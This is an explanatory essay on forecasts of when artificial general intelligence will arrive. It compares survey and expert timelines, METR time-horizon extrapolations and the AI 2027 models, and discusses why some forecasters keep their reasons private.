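# Short AGI timelines and the evidence their holders withhold

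## What a timeline forecast says and how far forecasts differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a named milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Researchers, survey groups and public forecasting sites produce timelines, and their central estimates range from 2027 to the last years of the century. Some people who expect AGI within about five years say their strongest reasons would be dangerous to publish. Everyone else then has to judge how much weight to give reasons they cannot read.

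In December 2024, Kaj Sotala posted *What Are the Strongest Arguments for Very Short Timelines?* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He had seen many people there give timelines of five years or less. They mostly gave one of three reasons: they had thought hard about the question but would not explain their thinking, people at AI companies seemed to believe in short timelines, or short timelines felt right given recent progress. None of these gives readers the steps that led to the conclusion.

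Sotala noted that most machine-learning researchers seemed to disagree with short timelines. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the 50% date was either 23 or 92 years away, depending on the wording of the question. At a 2024 workshop, 16.6% of 138 researchers chose "5 years or less", and 37% chose twenty years or more. Several people answered Sotala with public arguments, though one who had for years predicted AGI around 2027 admitted to "refusing to give my full details".

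### Dates and distributions

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when AGI might arrive, with some probability that it never does. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The tails are the small probabilities of very early or very late arrival.

"50% by 2029" is therefore a much weaker claim than "AGI in 2029". Someone who holds it gives the other 50% to later years, and may give 2029 itself only 10 or 15%. This is easy to miss in a headline. One answer to Sotala opened with superintelligence arriving between January and August 2026, but a few lines later its writer put the chance at 20%. August 2026 has passed without superintelligence, an outcome the writer had given an 80% chance.

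Brendan Halstead's figures show how much can sit in the later years. He forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a small research group, which uses a milestone called Automated Coder: an AI so good at programming that the leading company, if it had to choose, would keep the AI and let its human programmers go. In August 2026 he gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, having cut both numbers from the group's model because he found the model too confident. Suppose that January 2030 comes without an Automated Coder. The 60% is gone, and the 20 points that lay between 2030 and 2035 are now half of the 40 that remain. His median would move to January 2035 on that fact alone, and he need not have made any mistake. (In practice he would also have learned other things by then.)

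The distribution has a longer tail on the late side. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog attributes this partly to slower projected growth in computing power and human labour in later years. Evidence against a short timeline can therefore make a forecast both later and less certain, because the same probability is spread over more years.

*AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, is the best-known example of a scenario whose date readers can take for a prediction. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, told the podcast AXRP in episode *50* (2026) that the scenario's overall pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By the time the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median reached the end of 2029 in August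 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, then moved earlier.

A single probability can also obscure the reasoning behind a forecast. The LessWrong essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that such a number combines questions for which the forecaster has a worked-out model with questions for which they have none, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in fifteen years.

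### How far one observation should move a forecast

Updating is easiest in odds. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3: one part for, three parts against. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence for or against the claim, even if it seems striking.

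Some researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research sooner than the AI Futures Project does. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reasons that if nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the forecast starts at 25%. If the milestone is coming by 2029, there might be a 95% chance that some insiders expect it. If it is not coming, the chance might still be 80%, because a large industry will probably contain a few optimists anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the forecast from 25% to 28%. If no insider expected it, the ratio would be 0.05 divided by 0.20, or 0.25, and the forecast would fall to about 8%.

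The same calculation applies to a reason that someone will not share. The reason may have a likelihood ratio of ten for the person who holds it, but readers know only that the person claims to have it. How much weight that claim deserves depends on how often people would make it if they were wrong. The ratios for several such claims can be multiplied only to the extent that the claims don't derive from one another.

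For this reason it helps to know which kind of belief a forecaster is reporting. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own study of the arguments. An all-things-considered view also takes in what other people think, and moving towards someone because they hold a view is deference. Kokotajlo's August forecast contains both. One of its inputs is how fast the extra speed that AI gives to programmers doubles. From surveys of Anthropic's employees he derived about three and a half months. His stated median was five, because, as the AI Futures Project explains, he partly deferred to Lifland and to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both sense a slower trend. A reader who cited Kokotajlo's five months as support for Lifland's slower estimate would be counting Lifland twice. (The group itself uses "all-things-considered" more broadly, for any adjustment to what its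 model puts out.)

### Grounds for withholding evidence

People who keep evidence back do so on at least three grounds, and the grounds call for different reactions.

One reason to withhold evidence is hazard, the fear that it would help someone build AGI sooner. A respondent to Sotala who held back details about giving language models a better memory explained, "Convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress." Only the holder judges whether the evidence is hazardous, and the holder can revise that judgement. The same respondent had come to think that capable teams would work out the ideas anyway, and that it mattered more for safety researchers to take short timelines seriously.

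Commercial secrecy protects a company's advantage over rivals, so a company has reason to hide a training method or the results of an unreleased model even if nobody there thinks they are dangerous. It has much less reason to do so once the product is on sale.

A confidentiality agreement or other legal duty can bind a person who believes that publication would harm nobody. Such an agreement would normally cover failed training runs as well as successful ones, so readers can infer little from this kind of silence about whether the hidden evidence supports short timelines. A person who stays silent because they think publication would be dangerous, however, presumably knows of something that works.

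Outsiders can find it hard to tell why evidence was withheld. In 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might help a competitor, or anyone trying to build AGI, and the redaction does not show which concern prompted it.

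Much unpublished reasoning falls under none of these headings. Another respondent to Sotala had a longer draft that was too messy to post and lacked the time to tidy it, but offered a link to people who really wanted it.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The newest forecasts followed METR's investigation, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the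 chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%. The two views may be closer than they sound, because a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 is enough to move a forecast from 45% to 55%.

Broader groups usually give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, in the Romanian outlet Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. The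 AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median forecast of participants in an earlier round of a public forecasting survey. Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, has separate questions on weakly general AI and on the first general AI system. Its medians below are from 26 July 2026.

| Forecast | Endpoint | Central forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | More likely than not in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
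| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Slowdown would lengthen it |
| AI Futures Project (Halstead), August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear at the time |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
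| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
| AI Futures Project, survey entrants | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | None stated |
| Cybernews poll in Playtech, October 2026 | AI at the level of a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Middle answer: three to five years away | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Arrival before 2100 |
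| AI Impacts in Portfolio, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption (2023 wording of the question) |
| AI Impacts in Portfolio, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | None stated |

### Where the spread comes from

The last two rows come from one survey and are 56 years apart. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows how the wording of a question can produce such a gap. AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. The first group's 50% date was 2047 and the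 second's was 2116. AI Impacts assigned the phrasings at random, so the 69-year gap is unlikely to come from differences between the groups. The dates are also in the wrong order, because machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers also find the size of the gap unclear.

A survey median in this field is uncertain by decades. In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each set, averaged the curves, and published the date at which the average crosses 50%, so the date is not any one respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

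Labels add to the confusion. The forecasting survey with the 2030 median asks about "human-level machine intelligence", which is easily confused with AI Impacts' "high-level machine intelligence" but covers only cognitive tasks, so it excludes plumbing and surgery. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the AI Impacts endpoint as doing most professions about as well as a typical human, a far lower standard than the one respondents read. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, mostly avoids "AGI" in her post on timelines because experts use it in such different ways. The meaning of "short" has also changed. She recalls that before ChatGPT it could mean ten or twenty years.

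Forecasters who name the same milestone can still disagree about what counts as reaching it. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributes part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo over the Automated Coder to how reliable it must be to qualify. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a commenter expects the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland does, but expects AI that matches top experts at virtually everything later than he does, so which of them has "shorter timelines" depends on the milestone.

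The conditions attached to a forecast matter about as much. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is the median date if most of its panellists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel gave a median 80% chance of that. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. The 40% is rough because both figures are medians over a panel. In an earlier round the institute asked what share of the panel would judge the world closest to a "rapid progress" scenario in 2030, and the average expert said 23%. The institute's report originally presented that share as the probability of that scenario, but the institute later reworded it, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* records.

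Who responds also affects survey results, in both directions. The 2026 review warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The latest AI Impacts survey had a 10% response rate, and its report suggests that it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less and less at the venues where the survey found its names.

These differences don't explain all of the spread. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, and it has since moved earlier. By AGI he means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a harder test than matching a 90th-percentile professional, yet his date is some twenty years before the LEAP experts'. A harder test should make his date later, so definitions cannot explain the gap, and a condition about slowdowns seems unlikely to account for two decades.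 The two camps expect different rates of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam thinks the short-timeline camp has misread the data, because figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply, and this difference was still growing between June and October.

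## The case for five years from public evidence

Most public arguments for a short timeline extend a trend in what AI can do or in the computing power behind it. Readers can check the arithmetic, so the dispute is over whether the trend will last and whether its endpoint would be AGI. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding.

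### Extrapolating time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR hires professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length where that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time the AI spends on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

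A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and much worse on others. METR originally gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. The doubling time was 196 days for a trend line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024.

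To extrapolate, count the doublings between the current horizon and the target, then multiply by the doubling time:

doublings = log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

A work-month of about 167 hours is 31 times 320 minutes, or about 5 doublings. A work-year of about 2,000 hours is 375 times 320 minutes, or about 8.6 doublings. At 89 days each, 8.6 doublings take a little over two years.

| Doubling time | Trend measured from | Work-month horizon | Work-year horizon |
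|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | 1.2 years (February 2027) | 2.1 years (December 2027) |
| 131 days | 2023 | 1.8 years (September 2027) | 3.1 years (December 2028) |
| 196 days | 2019 | 2.7 years (July 2028) | 4.6 years (June 2030) |

All three trends reach a work-year within five years of November 2025. Errors in the starting point hardly change this. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, the low end would delay the dates by about four months and the high end would bring them forward by about five. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%, which delays the dates by another month or two.

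The required success rate matters more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon is only 4 hours in the chart that Naam reproduces. If that ratio holds, reaching an 80% chance of completing a work-year task takes two more doublings than a 50% chance does. On the 196-day trend, that adds about a year and brings the total to more than five years.

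The LessWrong essay *METR Time Horizons* says the faster recent trend suggests a median of about three years to AGI. It also expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can quickly multiply its spending on reinforcement learning while that spending is small, but once it is most of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

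### Assumptions behind the dates

The table assumes that the trend holds, that METR can measure it, and that a model with a work-year horizon would be AGI.

So far the trend has held or sped up. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she put only a 20% chance on more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, then scored about 12 hours, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In March METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview, which scored at least 16 hours. That favours the 89-day trend, which predicts about 14 hours for the end of that month, over the 196-day trend, which predicts about 8. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours, which barely excludes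 the slower trend's prediction.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the set nearly saturated. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Timing one person on a work-year task would take a year, so it seems unlikely that anyone will check the last column of the table directly.

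The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. (METR thinks the new set is better, but that it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.)

A tenfold increase in time horizon is also easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so early progress looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was. This weakens the extrapolation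 less than one might expect, because growth did not slow once models had passed the easier range. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 113 days.

METR says that a long time horizon does not imply AGI. The human times it uses are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project, and a computer can score the results of most of its tasks, unlike those of most jobs. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in horizon takes 3.3 doublings, which is ten months on the fastest trend in the table and 21 on the slowest. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's would therefore reach the same horizon about one and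 a half to three and a half years later, if it improves at the same pace.

Naam's figures from inside companies suggest that the lag behind benchmarks may be large even in AI research. He estimates that the 80%-success horizon on real work is about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, respectively 41 and 33 times shorter than benchmark trends imply. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or less than two years at four months each, and Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. But the gap has also widened since June, which is a greater threat to short timelines. If the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, forecasts can't be corrected by a fixed factor. Naam's comparison covers only four months, though, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from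 23% to 46% between March and October.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

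### Benchmarks plus gaps

In December 2024, Eli Lifland answered Sotala with what he calls the "benchmarks + gaps" argument, which does not depend on equating a time horizon with AGI. It starts from an endpoint, AI that speeds up algorithmic progress in AI research to about five times what it would be without any AI released after 2024. Lifland thought this would take nearly full automation of research engineering (implementing and monitoring experiments), plus judgement about which experiments to run that is at least as good as a middling researcher's at a leading company.

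He then chose RE-Bench as the benchmark closest to that endpoint. It consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering on which METR had compared AI agents with human experts. From past trends, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2025, scoring so high that it could no longer measure improvement.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't run a research project. Lifland listed the abilities it would lack: handling longer tasks, handling tasks with poor feedback on progress, working in large existing codebases, and working clearly faster or more cheaply than a person. He also allowed for gaps nobody had thought of. For each gap, the forecaster estimates how long closing it would take at 2024's pace, then adjusts for growth in computing power and for the help AI gives along the way. Lifland found it quite plausible that AI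 would close them all by the end of 2028, with AGI perhaps a year later.

The endpoint depends on how quickly companies cross the gaps and whether the list omits any. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose saturation comes at the end of 2025 and each of the four gaps takes nine months to cross. Crossing them one after another would take until the end of 2028. If AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast throughout, it would take until the end of 2027, or less time if companies can work on several gaps at once. But one unlisted gap of three years, at the original pace, would move the endpoint to the end of 2031.

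Lifland called the time needed to cross the gaps the most important part of the argument and the part he was least sure of. Data on it were so scarce that someone could expect a gap to take ten years without contradicting any of them. He expected the argument to get stronger as harder benchmarks appeared. METR's evaluation-design task is such a benchmark, since it tests research judgement with little feedback. The result suggests that this gap was still open nearly two years later. One result of zero can't show how wide the gap is, because a model that just misses being useful scores the same as one that is nowhere near useful.

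### How AI 2027 turned these arguments into dates

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used both arguments in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. They estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding for AI research far faster than a company's best engineer and runs in many copies at once. In one model, they extended METR's horizons to the length they thought such a coder would need. In the other, they estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench and added the time needed to close the gaps, including some new ones such as managing several projects that affect one another.

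Each forecaster gave a range for every uncertain quantity. A computer then drew values from those ranges thousands of times, and the resulting distribution of dates was the forecast. In the scenario itself, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it concerns a curve to which the forecasters had given substantial weight, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, then all the doublings together take

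T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, which is less than four years if the first doubling takes four and a half months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so an AI limited to one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as an AI that could manage one-hour tasks. titotal argued that neither theory nor the historical data justified so much weight on this curve, and that people should not base major decisions on the model.

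Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms and corrected the model, which made its dates somewhat later. He still defended the accelerating curve. An AI that could do everything people do would have no upper limit on its horizon, so a curve that leads to such an AI must bend upwards somewhere. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may also take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He added that people have to plan around some forecast, and that a flawed explicit model can still be better than intuition.

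His defence makes an eventual bend plausible, but the date depends on when the bend begins, which his defence leaves open. METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The shorter doubling times since then are some evidence for acceleration, but a single change of pace around 2024 would also explain them.

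The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025. The new one put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that most qualitative predictions were on track, but measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had AI solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, by mid-2025, when the best model solved about 75%. If the whole scenario ran at 65% speed, the 23 months between its publication and the superhuman coder would become 35, and the coder would arrive in March 2028.

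Two months later, the group predicted an Automated Coder about a year and a half sooner. It had switched to METR's version 1.1, added newer models, and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Those changes came from measurements, but Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he assumed an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Tripling the horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this judgement alone moved his date about six months earlier.

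By August the forecasters had become unhappy with the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in it: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assume that the uplift minus one doubles, so if programmers now work at twice their unaided speed, the next three doublings take them to three, five and nine times. Uplift at least describes real work, though forecasters still have to decide how much uplift amounts to full automation.

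METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. The scenario had been too fast for 2025, but on this one measure it now looked slightly too slow. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end the scenario would probably still be too fast.

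The November revision also depends partly on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the assessment "is missing too much". Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that forecasters needed the assessment, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been publicly describing their internal pace. He thinks many people should have revised their dates months earlier.

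### The years of fastest compute growth

Vladimir Nesov and Lukas Gloor, who both write on LessWrong, have argued that AGI is most likely to arrive while the computing power used in training is growing fastest. Companies have raised it quickly by spending more each year, but they can't multiply their spending indefinitely. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov expects spending growth to slow after about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After such a slowdown, training compute would grow mainly as chips improve.

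Suppose training compute grows 3.5-fold a year now and 1.4-fold a year after the slowdown. Six years at the fast rate multiply compute by about 1,800, which would take 22 years at the slow rate. If AGI needs some unknown amount of compute, training compute is now rising through the possible amounts almost four times as fast as it will later. Each year before the slowdown should therefore get almost four times the probability of each year after it.

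This explains why someone might put a lot of probability on the next few years and then expect a long wait if nothing happens. Getting to a 50% chance within five years requires a further assumption about how much compute AGI needs. Suppose it needs at most a million times as much as today's largest training run, with probability spread evenly over those six factors of ten. Three more years of fast compute growth and two of slow growth would cover about 1.9 of those factors, which gives a 32% chance. To get 50%, the upper limit has to fall to about 7,000 times today's largest run. That limit can't come from the compute argument, so it needs some other basis, such as how capable current systems already seem.

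Commercial success would also spread the probability over more years, because if AI earns enough to pay for much larger training runs, fast growth in training compute would continue into the 2030s. Better algorithms have a similar effect because they let companies do more with the same compute. Nesov's supporters could reply that researchers need compute to find and test those algorithms.

### Whether success carries over to new problems

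All of these arguments assume that the methods behind recent progress will keep working on problems unlike those AI has already solved. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies this assumption. Demski gave about a 50% chance that rapidly self-improving general AI would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen set out to argue only that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely.

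He thinks many people with short timelines see AI doing more and more tasks and conclude that it will soon do truly novel ones, without explaining why one would lead to the other. In his view, a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found only a few. He distinguishes having an idea for oneself from copying it. He thinks a child works out what a chair is largely alone and then attaches the word, whereas a language model starts from what people have already written. He also points out that AI needs far more data than people do, and that a person who knew everything a language model knows could do much more with it.

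Demski began with a simple extrapolation. GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school pupil, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once, so it would be odd for progress to stop at about the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that stopping there would not be odd, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

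Demski's better argument is that companies have repeatedly changed their methods when the old ones reached a limit. Training on human text limits a model to roughly what people can write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is usually more than they can write. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, removes the human judge. The model tries many lines of reasoning, and the company trains it further on those that worked. Demski counted two such changes in the four years before the dialogue and saw no reason for them to stop in the next four.

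Another participant in their discussions objected that Demski could propose a fix for each known shortcoming and still be proved wrong by one that nobody had named. Demski replies that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again. AI also doesn't have to match people at everything, as long as it becomes good enough at AI research to help remove its own remaining weaknesses. On data, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models to about GPT-2's level on roughly as much language as a person encounters. This is good evidence against a fixed data requirement, but weaker evidence about whether models can solve new problems, since GPT-2 was not good at that either.

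Some of what they agreed on now looks less plausible. Demski had found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually produced a plausible proof with a basic error. By July 2026 an AI had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that nobody had known to be related. That counts against the strongest version of Benson-Tilsen's view, in which models only recombine existing human writing in familiar ways. It doesn't settle whether AI can come up with the concepts a new field needs.

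Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, calls the Erdős result impressive but doubts that such successes will carry over quickly. In July 2026 he listed 14 mistakes people make about AGI timelines. One is to think that the current benchmark is the last. AI has repeatedly gone from weak scores to saturating a test, and then people have noticed another ability it lacked. There may be one more such gap or ten. This is the problem of unlisted gaps in Lifland's argument. Another mistake is to extend a trend that has no clear finish line. Ord says that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon would count as AGI, and the AI Futures Project conceded much the same in August.

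Ord also warns against assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. He expects compute growth to slow for much the same reasons as Nesov, but does not conclude that AGI will probably come before the slowdown. His median date for transformative AI, which he defines partly as AI that at least doubles the pace of science, is 2038. The expected slowdown can support either view, depending on how close one thinks current systems are to AGI.

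He also doubts the method Demski relied on most. Training on checkable answers works because a model can make a hundred thousand attempts at a proof and learn which ones succeeded. To learn to run a profitable café this way, an AI would first need a hundred thousand failed attempts at running one. Demski expects some of the skill learned on checkable problems to transfer to other problems, and so far some has. METR's November results fit both views, with fast progress where a computer can check the answer and poor results where people have to judge it.

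The most important mistake Ord identifies, for forecasts that rely on automated research, may be treating AI research as only programming or only a series of small improvements. Researchers also choose which experiments to run and occasionally invent a new kind of system, and if those steps limit progress, faster coding won't help for long. METR looked for such limits during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. This is the most direct answer to Ord so far, but readers cannot check it without the redacted analysis.

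## The case for keeping some reasons private

An account of what still slows AI research would help readers judge a short timeline, but it would also help anyone trying to build AGI decide what to work on next. People who withhold evidence for safety reasons mostly have this double use in mind, and it affects some kinds of argument much more than others.

Extrapolating a trend reveals little about how to build AGI. Learning that time horizons double every few months doesn't show anyone how to bring about the next doubling. The risk grows when a forecaster tries to answer objections to the trend, because showing that little is missing requires naming the missing parts and explaining how they fit together. Lifland's "benchmarks + gaps" argument, for example, depends on how quickly companies close each gap. If a sceptic thinks AI is ten years away from a good long-term memory, someone else's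 hunch that it will take one year shouldn't move them much. A description of a method that looks likely to work might, especially with an explanation of how it would fit into existing systems, but that description would also be a research plan.

The same problem arises with Benson-Tilsen's view that people have found only a few of the ideas a strong mind needs. The most convincing reply would be to list the rest. If the people with the best replies keep them private, the published case for short timelines will be weaker than the full case, and weakest at the points sceptics attack. But the published case would look the same if nobody had good replies.

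Nathan Helm-Burger, who replied to Sotala in 2024, had expected AGI around 2027 for years and would not give his full reasons in public. His date looks less unusual now that Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But they relied heavily on measurements from after he wrote, so their agreement does little to test his private reasons.

### Spreading an idea and drawing attention to it

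The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Sometimes the danger lies in specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen. With an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without the details. A capable physicist who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and just knowing that something is possible can help. An attention hazard is the risk of harm from drawing attention to information that is already public.

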